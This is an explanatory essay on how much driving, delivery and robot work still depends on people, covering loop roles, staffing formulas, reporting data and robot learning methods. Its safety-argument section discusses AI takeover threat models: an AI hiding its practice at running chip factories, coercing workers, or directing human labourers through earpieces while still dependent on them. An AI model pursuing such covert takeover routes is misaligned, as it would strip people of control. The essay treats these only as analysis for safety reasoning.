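# Which tasks still keep people in the loop as robots and adaptive AI improve

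## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop, and why do safety arguments depend on it?

Keeping a person in the loop means designing an automated process so that somebody still does, approves or watches part of it. People use the phrase loosely, partly because it came to AI from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave acts; and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data.

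A person can have several different roles in a taxi ride. In an ordinary cab, the driver does the task. In a car that changes lanes only after its driver confirms, the driver approves. If the car drives itself while someone behind the wheel watches the road, that person supervises. Waymo, the largest driverless-car company in the United States, offers roughly the same service without a person behind the wheel. When a Waymo car meets an exception, a case it cannot handle alone, it requests remote assistance from an employee elsewhere. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent to about 43 cars, counting parked cars. The agents answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can use or reject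 their answers.

Other people keep the cars fit to drive. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) named four teams at its Arizona operations centre: technicians, dispatch, fleet response and rider support. *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, was still citing technicians, fleet operators and the crews who wire up charging stations as proof that driverless cars had not eliminated jobs in the cities they serve. Her remark concerns employment, and a technician rotating tyres cannot see a moving car or stop one.

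So the useful unit of analysis is the position, a place in a workflow defined by what its holder does, sees and can stop. One employee can hold several positions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides it when it gets a scan wrong, and reports the pattern of errors to whoever oversees the system as a whole.

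### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot proceed until that person acts, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can step in. If nobody is in a position to do either, people are out of the loop.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a good test for telling whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop, based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the process halts, and on the loop if it continues. They apply the test to an older scale of automation levels, on which "the computer acts if the human approves" sits one step below "the human has a limited time to veto". Although the two levels are adjacent, if the operator falls asleep, the computer does nothing under the approval rule but acts anyway under the veto rule.

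One driver can be in all three conditions during the same trip. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that needs confirmation for each lane change (in the loop), chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react (out of the loop for that second). They class setting the braking thresholds beforehand and reading the logs every week as looser forms of being on the loop, but neither lets a person intervene during the emergency stop.

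Waymo's remote agents do not fit this scheme well. They do not watch the cars, so they are not on the loop, and the software may discard their advice, so they are hardly a gate. If a car stands still until an agent answers, the agent is in the loop during the wait and out of it for the rest of the ride.

Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is prepared and placed to monitor a system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk, and they conclude that oversight always means being on the loop. That conclusion depends partly on their definition. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes warehouse software that reorders stock, where a person must be able to review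 each order and change its quantity or timing before it goes ahead. Most people would say that a clerk who reads those orders and corrects the bad ones is providing oversight, whether or not the orders need the clerk's approval. But Baum and Laux have a point that the two roles can conflict, because someone whose clicks keep a process running is part of it and may find it harder to judge with detachment.

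### Three safety arguments

The *dependence argument* holds that AI cannot do without people and so cannot afford to remove them.

1. AI systems run on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply.
2. An AI system with long-term goals has to keep running in order to reach them.
3. It could not take over the people's work without extensive practice, which people would notice.
4. Therefore such a system will not suddenly kill the people it relies on.

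AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made a version of this argument in a post replying to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts pointed out that people run the power plants. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship. Dexterous robots alone could not replace these workers, because most people have capable hands and still could not do the work without training. An AI could practice running the whole supply chain first, but hiding that it was running chip factories would be far harder than hiding a bad motive.

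The post concedes that its argument doesn't cover an AI without long-term goals, and that murder-suicide is possible. A reader commented that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial workarounds. This is a fair objection to the third premise, which relies on nobody having described a quiet route. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes a different approach that led to a compatible result. A small team tried to work out how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They decided that AI would need four things, including the ability to carry on without human support.

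Even if every premise of the dependence argument holds, its conclusion covers only people's survival and leaves open who is in charge. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that, with their machines and industry, could maintain and copy themselves with no humans alive. Cotra agrees that AI would have to reach that point before killing everyone, but finds it plausible that AI could take over the world while still needing people for physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how that might look, with labourers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee hopes people would not put up with it. Such labourers would be indispensable but would control nothing. The dependence argument can therefore count any job that keeps the physical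 system running, whatever the worker sees or knows.

The *intervention argument* is the one most people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

1. Automated systems sometimes fail in ways their builders did not prevent.
2. A person stands where the failure shows, with a control that can stop or correct it.
3. That person notices in time and uses the control.
4. Therefore the failure ends before it does serious harm.

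According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an economic case for human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, largely because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They doubt that people should approve every action, arguing that in most settings the approval becomes a formality or the firm loses to a less careful rival. Their approach relies mainly on people on the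 loop, backed by audits and automatic cut-outs.

An intervention can be much smaller than a full stop. Herrmann imagines a driver pausing a self-parking car while a group of preschoolers passes. If the car is about to roll over tree roots, the driver can briefly take the wheel or tell the car to change direction sooner this time, and the automation then resumes. Herrmann thinks people should have to look only at particular times, because a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured. This makes the job bearable, but it also makes the safety argument depend more on the third premise, since someone who looks only occasionally has to be looking when intervention is needed. That premise is a claim about human attention, and only evidence can settle it. The second premise also needs checking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns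 against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

The *refusal argument* is about people who misuse power, with or without AI.

1. Seizing or keeping power illegitimately takes the work of many people.
2. Some of them will refuse when the wrong is plain.
3. When enough of them refuse, the project stalls.
4. Therefore the need for many hands limits what a small group can do.

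Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, is a recent statement of this argument. It lists soldiers who follow orders, officials who implement policies and citizens who comply. Anthropic worries that advanced AI could do their work and so remove the check that comes from needing their cooperation. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse as a soldier might, even when the request comes from Anthropic. This moves part of the check into software that one company trains. Unlike soldiers, who can disagree with one another, copies of one model would presumably tend to refuse or comply together.

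By the same reasoning, a hostile AI can be hindered by its need for human help. Vermeer's list of requirements includes persuading humans to help, and AI Impacts responds to the suggestion that an AI might coerce or charm skilled workers by noting that it would have to win over many of them in many countries. The positions that matter are those whose holders can delay the work by leaving, know enough to see what the work is for, and are free to leave. Coups and strikes are cases that test these conditions.

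### One job can serve one argument and fail another

Jobs differ in how much they support the dependence and intervention arguments. A cleaner at a robotaxi depot adds a little to the dependence argument, because passengers will not ride in filthy cars. If one cleaner walked out, very little would change, but if they all did, the fleet might be off the road within days. The job adds nothing to the intervention argument, because the cleaner sees cars only when they are parked and cannot stop one on the road.

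| Position | Dependence | Intervention | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot cleaner | Yes, until a machine does the work | No | Only if many leave together |
| Remote assistance agent | For exceptions only | Weak: acts when the car sends a request | Only if cars cannot go on without an answer |
| Safety driver who watches the road | No, if the car can already drive alone | Yes, if attentive | Little: the car can leave without them |
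| Clerk who approves orders unread | No: a script could click | No | Yes: withholding the click stops the order |

The clerk, who approves orders without reading them, is useless as an overseer. But the system cannot proceed without the clerk's click, so a clerk who did read an order and objected could block it.

### Three reasons a person stays

A person may keep a role because the machine cannot do the task, the person costs less, or a rule requires a person. Each reason stops applying under different conditions.

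When a person is kept in the loop because the machine can't do the whole job, they are needed until the machine is good enough, and it is hard to predict when that will be. Lee argues that for many tasks a robot can do 99% of the work, but somebody still has to be on site for the rest, whether at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space full of cable. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

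Some people stay in the loop because replacing them with a machine would cost too much. Lee notes that most firms don't need a humanoid robot if a simpler machine can do 90% of a task and a worker can set the box of parts beside it. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well when Lee first saw them, but six years later they still weren't everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are thin margins, upkeep and the engineering needed to make them more reliable. Positions kept for cost reasons disappear place by place as machines get cheaper, and they can come back if wages fall or spare parts become more expensive.

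A rule that requires human involvement stays in force until someone changes it, however good the machine becomes. The AI Act forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars but have since loosened the requirement. Companies also set their own rules, which they can relax without a vote or a public notice. One energy-industry practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wants people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. A company cannot do that in a defence project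 described in the same study, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

How well each safety argument holds depends on which of these reasons applies. The dependence argument holds fully only where machines cannot do the work. Where people are merely cheaper, a substitute exists, although Cotra points out that an AI able to run the power grid through robots might still struggle if nobody had deployed those robots before the people were gone. A rule requiring two people to review a biometric match does not make an AI system need them, but it can support the intervention argument if both people actually check the match. A rule is weak support for the refusal argument, because a government that wants to remove people who might refuse its orders may also write the rule.

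## How can one measure how much a task still depends on people?

The number of jobs depends on both how much human work each unit of output takes and how much output there is, so a job count doesn't measure either one separately. People often count jobs to show that automation still needs workers, as Waymo's co-chief executive did when she cited the technicians and charging-station crews behind the company's cars.

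Suppose that a delivery company employs 1,000 people and that each delivery takes an hour of human work. Machines then take over 99% of that work, leaving 36 seconds per delivery. If the company grows until it makes a hundred times as many deliveries, it still employs 1,000 people:

people employed = (units of output × human hours per unit) ÷ hours each person works

The count can also fall when no machine has improved, simply because customers order less.

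Job figures therefore need output figures beside them, and California publishes some for robotaxis. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, the company's busiest month in the state. Nearly half the miles its cars drove were without a passenger, so the service would look much less dependent on people if measured by human hours per mile rather than per ride.

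The human share of the work can also be misleading. If a person spends the remaining 36 seconds carrying the parcel up a staircase that no machine can climb, each delivery depends on a person as much as before, and one absent worker now holds up a hundred times as many parcels.

### Six things to record

| Measure | What to record | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | Human acts that change what the machine is doing, per hour of operation, with the type and length of each | Easy routes and idle hours lower the rate |
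| Staffing ratio | Machines in use per person on duty, at busy and quiet times | Parked machines inflate it |
| Unattended time | How long the work stays acceptable after everyone leaves | A lax idea of "acceptable" lengthens it |
| What the person sees | Video, alarms and delays, and whether the person watches all the time or only after a request | More screens can mean less understanding |
| What the person can stop | One movement, one machine or the whole fleet, and how quickly | The machine may be free to ignore the instruction |
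| People needed in total | Everyone the work requires, including repairers and cleaners, and the minimum at each site | Contractors may be missing from company figures |

A count of interventions is hard to interpret unless it separates advice from control. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's driverless-vehicle rules that took effect in 2026, has a usable distinction. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to stop safely, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Giving ten pieces of advice in an hour is a very different workload from ten spells of remote driving, and it gives the operator different chances to prevent a crash.

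In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure how long a single robot can go unattended by its *neglect time*, the time from when its user last paid attention to it until its performance drops below the lowest level the user accepts. In their example, a robot drives in whatever compass direction it receives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the time it takes to reach the next obstacle.

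Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect time can be inflated by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the tree. Judging performance from moment to moment can also mislead. A robot may be closing fast on its target while heading into a dead end that it will have to back out of.

A fleet's unattended time can be much longer or shorter than the neglect time of its robots. One robot may get stuck after ten minutes while the other 99 keep working. Or every robot may drive without error until evening, when nobody is there to plug in the chargers. The dependence argument concerns the unattended time of the whole system, and measuring that would require a trial without staff.

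Researchers often describe AI agents by a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes half the time. People can easily mistake this benchmark figure for a measure of how much a task still depends on people. Zhu and Cai caution that it doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave the agent alone, because a 50% success rate is too low for many real uses and the hours measure a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it.

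What the person sees is probably the hardest of the six to record, because an operator can watch a video feed without understanding the scene. Varga and Haidegger argue in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that 5G networks can now meet the needs of most remote work under good conditions, and that the operator's awareness and workload increasingly limit performance. They had five people use a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it, over a link with under 20 milliseconds of delay. Performance still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback generally helped the experienced operators, but it added to the mental load of the novices, who struggled to interpret it.

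A study of five people that didn't measure workload can't establish much. Still, Varga and Haidegger also cite research in which extra cameras and sensors made it hard for operators to keep a coherent picture of the scene. They divide an operator's job into perceiving, understanding, predicting, deciding and acting. A list of the available video feeds covers only perceiving. A better record would also include operators' answers to questions, asked mid-shift, about what the machine is doing and what it will do next.

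### How small error rates add up

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds almost independent, but most jobs have many steps. If every step has to succeed, and failures strike at random, the chance of finishing a job without help is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of getting one step right and *n* is the number of steps. With 50 steps at 99% each, the robot finishes about 60% of its jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 95%. So an improvement of less than one percentage point per step cuts the jobs that need a person from about 40 in 100 to five. To finish 99% of its jobs, the robot would have to get about 99.98% of steps right.

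If a person fixes each failed step and the robot then carries on, the success rate per step can also be used to estimate interventions per hour. A 50-step job with a 99% success rate per step needs half an intervention on average, so a robot that does ten such jobs an hour needs help about five times an hour. At 99.9%, it needs help about once every two hours.

But real failures tend to cluster. A picking robot might handle boxes almost perfectly but fail with nearly every clear plastic bag. It would then finish more jobs without human help than the formula predicts from its average error rate, and the warehouse could send the bags straight to a person.

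The formula also leaves out recovery. If the robot notices every failed step and retries it once with the same 99% chance of success, only one step in 10,000 fails twice, and the robot finishes 99.5% of its 50-step jobs. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes about 78%. A robot also doesn't ask for help with mistakes it hasn't noticed, such as packing the wrong item. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the robot makes few mistakes or that it fails to notice them, and someone has to check the finished work to tell which.

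A single success is weak evidence of how little a task depends on people. Zhu and Cai describe τ-bench, a test of AI agents on service tasks, in which agents that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it on every one of several attempts. If attempts are independent, a machine that finishes a job 60% of the time will finish three in a row only 22% of the time.

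### How many robots can one person run?

Olsen and Goodrich call this number the *fan-out*. It depends on the neglect time (NT) and on the interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person must spend on a robot before leaving it alone again. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to IE ÷ (IE + NT). The fan-out (FO) is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IE) ÷ IE

If a robot needs one minute of attention and then runs alone for nine minutes (its neglect time), it takes a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten such robots, which is a fan-out of ten. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the attention to 30 seconds. Someone driving an ordinary car can hardly look away, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one.

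Longer neglect time doesn't help if the person has to put in more effort to get it. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time unaided, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person gains nothing.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula with simulated robots in a maze. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots available, raced to find ten targets for cash prizes. The simplest type of robot stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off and kept trying, and a third planned a path around the obstacles within its sensor range. On average, people kept 1.46 of the simple robots moving, 2.94 of the bouncing ones and 5.11 of the planners.

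Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly because most of it happens in the user's head. Instead, they calculated it from the formula, dividing the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. All three robot types had the same controls, so interaction time should have been the same for each, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is decent support for the formula, but it is a consistency check and not a measurement of anyone's effort.

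The formula fitted less well at the extremes. When Olsen and Wood sped up the simple robots, the fan-out fell to 0.89, meaning one person couldn't keep even a single robot moving the whole time. The computed effort per robot also changed.

The surroundings mattered about as much as the robot. The fan-out of the planning robots rose from 5.11 to 9.09 when obstacles covered 22% of the maze instead of 35%, and fell to 3.97 when users had to scroll through the original maze on a smaller display. So a company can't assume that a staffing ratio from an easy site will hold at a hard one, or even at the same site with worse screens.

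The formula also tends to overestimate how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Wood first measured how long each robot could run by itself, then found that people left it alone for much less time. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early, or didn't trust it to get round a tree. These were simulated robots that never crashed, so people would presumably trust real ones less. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) accounts for this with a new model that separates how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated the number of robots a person could run. The further the person's estimate was from the robot's actual time, the further people fell short of the maximum the robots allowed.

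If that is right, better robots may not reduce staffing until their operators have learned to rely on them. But operators who rely on them too much are slow to return to a robot that has stopped.

### When many machines need help at once

Fan-out is an average, and requests for help don't arrive at neat intervals. Call centres have long dealt with the same problem, and they start from the *offered load*:

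offered load = requests per hour × hours needed to handle each request

The offered load is the number of requests for help per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes, and it equals the average number of operators who will be busy. If a thousand machines each need two minutes of help every ten hours, they make 100 requests an hour in total. Each request takes a thirtieth of an hour, so the offered load is about 3.3 operators.

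Three operators could not keep up with the requests. For larger teams, a standard queueing formula called Erlang C gives the delays if requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others. With four operators, about two-thirds of requests have to wait, and the average delay over all requests is about two minutes. With six, only 15% wait, and the average delay is about seven seconds. Six operators are therefore enough, or one for every 167 machines. The fan-out formula gives about 300 machines per person from the same figures because it leaves no spare capacity for busy moments.

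Now suppose heavy snow, a network failure or a bad software update affects every machine at once, and each machine asks for help every 15 minutes. The result is 4,000 requests an hour, an offered load of 133 operators. The six on duty can answer 180 requests an hour. If each machine stands still until somebody answers and then runs for at most 15 minutes before getting stuck again, fewer than 50 of the thousand will be working at any moment.

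Each request would probably take longer as well. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows. If the average interaction went from two minutes to four, the load would be 267 operators.

The figure of 133 assumes that every machine needs its own answer, but machines with the same problem can sometimes share a solution. California's new rules let emergency officials declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid it. One message could prevent hundreds of separate requests. This works when somebody understands the cause and the remedy is the same everywhere, but it works less well when many machines are each stuck in a different snowdrift.

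The effect of an operator shortage also depends on whether a machine can wait safely. A shelf-moving robot that stops in a closed warehouse delays work, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. A staffing ratio from an ordinary day does not show what happens during a shortage, so a useful record would cover the worst hour as well as the average one.

One also has to convert the offered load into a number of employees. A desk staffed day and night needs 168 hours of cover a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Six such desks need about 25 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

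Help that must be given in person takes far more people than help over a video link. Six operators in one room can help machines anywhere, but somebody has to be beside a jammed gripper to fix it. Suppose the thousand machines are spread across 200 sites and the two minutes of help are physical. With one person on duty at each site, 200 people would be doing the work of 3.3. Sending out technicians wouldn't reduce that number if each round trip took two hours, because 100 trips an hour would also occupy 200 people. The same reasoning applies to Lee's example of the mine in Chile that needs somebody on site, and to Cotra's proposal to count the people that a given population of AI systems would need.

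### What the public data leave out

For years, California's disengagement reports were the best-known public figures on how often automated vehicles needed a person. They list the occasions when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or some other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the reports for December 2024 to November 2025, which cover only testing on the state's public roads. Companies didn't have to report disengagements in services running under a deployment permit, so the reports left out driverless cars in regular commercial service. The department also warns that it didn't design the reports for comparing companies. One company may test on harder streets than another, and a nervous safety driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one, as distrustful users did in the maze.

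California has now replaced these reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV agrees with commenters who wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". Leaving out routine takeovers is reasonable if the aim is to find dangerous faults, but they are a large part of what anyone studying dependence on people would want to count.

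California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report under rules that took effect in April 2026. Companies have had to report collisions since then. The other reports, which include miles travelled and, during testing, hard braking, started later, with the first monthly reports due in late August and the first quarterly ones at the end of September. Companies that run fully driverless cars must also report "vehicle immobilizations", monthly during testing and quarterly in regular service. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

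A company has to report an immobilization if an employee must come and move a driverless car, but not if the car stops behind a badly parked lorry, asks a remote assistant what to do and then drives around it. Together with the mileage figures, these reports should give the rate of failures that advice couldn't solve, for commercial services as well as tests. Companies have declined to publish how often their cars ask for advice. However, California requires a company's safety case, the argument for safety that it submits with its permit application, to describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly assistants respond, what data they see and how long the delays are.

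Crash reports are hard to compare between companies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US federal agency, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. Its current data run to May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may simply have a much bigger fleet. For driver-assistance systems in private cars, a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, so a company whose cars send back detailed data can look worse just because it learns of more crashes.

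According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, NHTSA plans to consider requiring reports of fleet size and mileage. Those figures would make it possible to calculate crash rates, but crash rates still wouldn't measure dependence on people. A crash that an attentive safety driver prevents never enters the data, so the rates miss more of the driver's contribution as the driver prevents more crashes.

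Robot sales figures show how many machines were bought, but not whether buyers still use them, how often they break or how many people look after them. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra put production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands of units and agreed that they were not very useful yet. Lee described a robot that would be uneconomical because it has to go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. Sales of such a robot could even rise as buyers replaced broken ones.

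Databases of occupational tasks describe the work more directly. The main American one, O\*NET, breaks occupations into short task descriptions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The paper notes that a task may look suitable for AI on paper and still depend on physical access, real-time reactions, precise execution or someone taking responsibility for the result.

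To capture some of this, the paper adds six scores from O\*NET's surveys of working conditions, including responsibility for other people's safety and the importance of being exact. Each score applies to a whole occupation, so a nurse's paperwork gets the same score for responsibility as a nurse's injections. None of the six measures physical access directly. Task descriptions also don't include how often exceptions occur or how long a person needs to resolve one, the two numbers needed to calculate the offered load.

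Indexes of "exposure" build on these task lists to estimate which jobs AI or robots could affect. Some rate what a language model could do in theory. Anthropic's index uses records of what people ask its model Claude to do, matched to O\*NET tasks. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) points out that measures of exposure to language models largely leave out physical tasks because of how they are built. Webb's 2019 robot index, derived from patents, reflects an earlier generation of machines that repeated programmed movements in orderly surroundings.

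Two indexes from 2026 cover physical work. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff score each physical task in O\*NET by whether robots that have already been demonstrated could do it, then combine the scores by occupation. *How exposed is work to robotics?* instead looks at the abilities that developers of physical AI are trying to build, and extends the results from occupations to industries and places. The first index is the better guide to what robots can do now, and the second to where change might come if the research succeeds. Neither measures how often a robot fails. A robot that has loaded a dishwasher in a demonstration might need help once a month or five times an hour, and the number of people still needed depends on how often it needs help.

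## What can robots now perceive, handle and learn on the job?

A conventional industrial robot needs little help as long as nothing around it changes. An engineer programs a path for the arm, which the arm then repeats. If a part arrives two centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it unless the engineer has added a sensor and a rule for that case. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, puts the number of industrial robots at five million in 2025. They work well in places that people have arranged to suit them, which an unfamiliar bedroom has not been.

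A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Developers train the network on recordings instead of programming the robot's path. Many of these recordings are made by teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot from a distance. The trained robot can attempt a job with objects in positions that no engineer planned for, but it can also fail in unexpected ways, so people have to test it to find out where it needs help.

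### From camera image to motor command

The American start-up Physical Intelligence trains VLAs for many kinds of robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe one that can make espresso. The robot has two arms with pincer-like grippers, one camera between the arms and another on each wrist. The model works in a cycle:

1. It receives the three camera images, the position of every joint and gripper, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
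2. Its largest part, a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, writes out the next small step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A smaller network called the action expert turns all of this into a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, 50 for each second of movement.
4. The motors carry out some or all of the sequence, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle starts again.

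If the cup slides, the next images show it in its new place and the next commands aim there.

Demonstrators often do the same thing in different ways. If half of them reach around a bottle to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average movement would knock the bottle over. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7*, VLAs typically avoid this with a technique that can represent several ways of moving. It starts from random numbers and refines them into one plausible movement. Their own model can also use pictures, drawn by a separate image generator, of what the cameras should show a moment later. These pictures help because the words "open the fridge door" don't specify how to grip the handle.

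Humanoid robots need faster control because they also have to balance. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes an early model in which a slow network interprets the scene and a fast one issues commands 200 times a second. In the version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast network also receives input from touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, and it controls the whole body down to individual fingers.

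In basic VLA training, developers adjust the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

Here *a* is the recorded movement, *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors registered, *ℓ* is the instruction, and π is the probability the model gives to that movement. Amin and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way, by imitation, can be no better than its demonstrators, and that its errors compound. If it nudges a cup a little too far, the cup may end up in a position that appears in none of the recordings.

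### How corrections become training data

Physical Intelligence's remedy is a method called RECAP, in which the robot practises and people help it improve:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong.
2. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how many time steps remain until the job is done.
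4. The system uses those estimates to score each action by how much it helped.
5. The developers retrain the robot on the good and the bad actions together, with a label on each.

The score, called the *advantage*, compares progress with what the second network expected:

advantage = steps expected before − (steps taken + steps expected after)

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 100 more steps. If it predicts 80 more after the next ten steps, the robot has saved ten steps and the advantage is +10. If the robot has instead dropped the cup and the prediction is 130, the advantage is −40. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and so does every human correction, whatever its score. On the job, the robot's instructions include the positive label, which steers it towards the kinds of action that went well.

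Amin and colleagues tested the method on four jobs, each with a time limit:

| Job | Time limit | Result after training with RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% success; 50% more finished per hour |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Under 90% success; failures roughly halved; output per hour more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% success; failures roughly halved; output per hour more than doubled |
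| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; output per hour doubled |

These are controlled tests, with set rules for passing and earlier versions of the model for comparison. The longest runs are closer to demonstrations. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but these durations don't tell us how often it failed. If each drink took the full 200 seconds, the robot would have made 234 drinks in 13 hours, and a 90% success rate would mean about 23 bad ones.

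The box robot learned from two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which a person could step in. The T-shirt robot improved without any corrections. In a stricter test, also without corrections, a robot that often folded shirts with the collar facing down learned to get it right 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mostly fix large mistakes, because taking over is disruptive and even experts do it unevenly. Practice can replace some of the corrector's work, but people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene for the next one.

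The same process runs at customers' sites. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two robot companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's general training, interventions per load fell by half. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Remote staff handle the exceptions and, in doing so, generate data for the next version of the model.

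If Ultra's percentage measures time, as Weave's does, an eight-hour shift includes about 17 minutes of human help. By the fan-out formula, one person could then look after about 28 such robots, before allowing for times when several need help at once. The remote staff are in effect training the software to need less help. Halving that help would double the number of robots each person could look after, so fewer staff would be needed.

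Physical Intelligence opened this process to other companies in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The companies upload demonstrations, train a model, test it on their own robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. One of them, Almond, spent four days getting the two-armed robot it makes to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly. Most of the robots ran on models hosted in the cloud, and some companies had trouble with their network connections, so a robot that needs no remote helper may still stop when its connection fails.

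People can also correct a robot by talking to it. Ai and colleagues coached a robot step by step as it put a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance that was new to it. They can then use the recorded instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. The robot then does the job without a coach.

Corrections become scarcer as the robot gets better, which slows this kind of learning. A fleet that does 1,000 jobs a day at 99% success produces ten failures a day to learn from. At 99.99% it produces one every ten days, and the next failure may have a different cause. A company can make up for this by running more robots, since a correction to one can improve them all. Otherwise, rare exceptions should take longer to disappear than common ones. This may partly explain why Waymo's progress beyond 99% was so hard to predict.

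### Unfamiliar homes and objects

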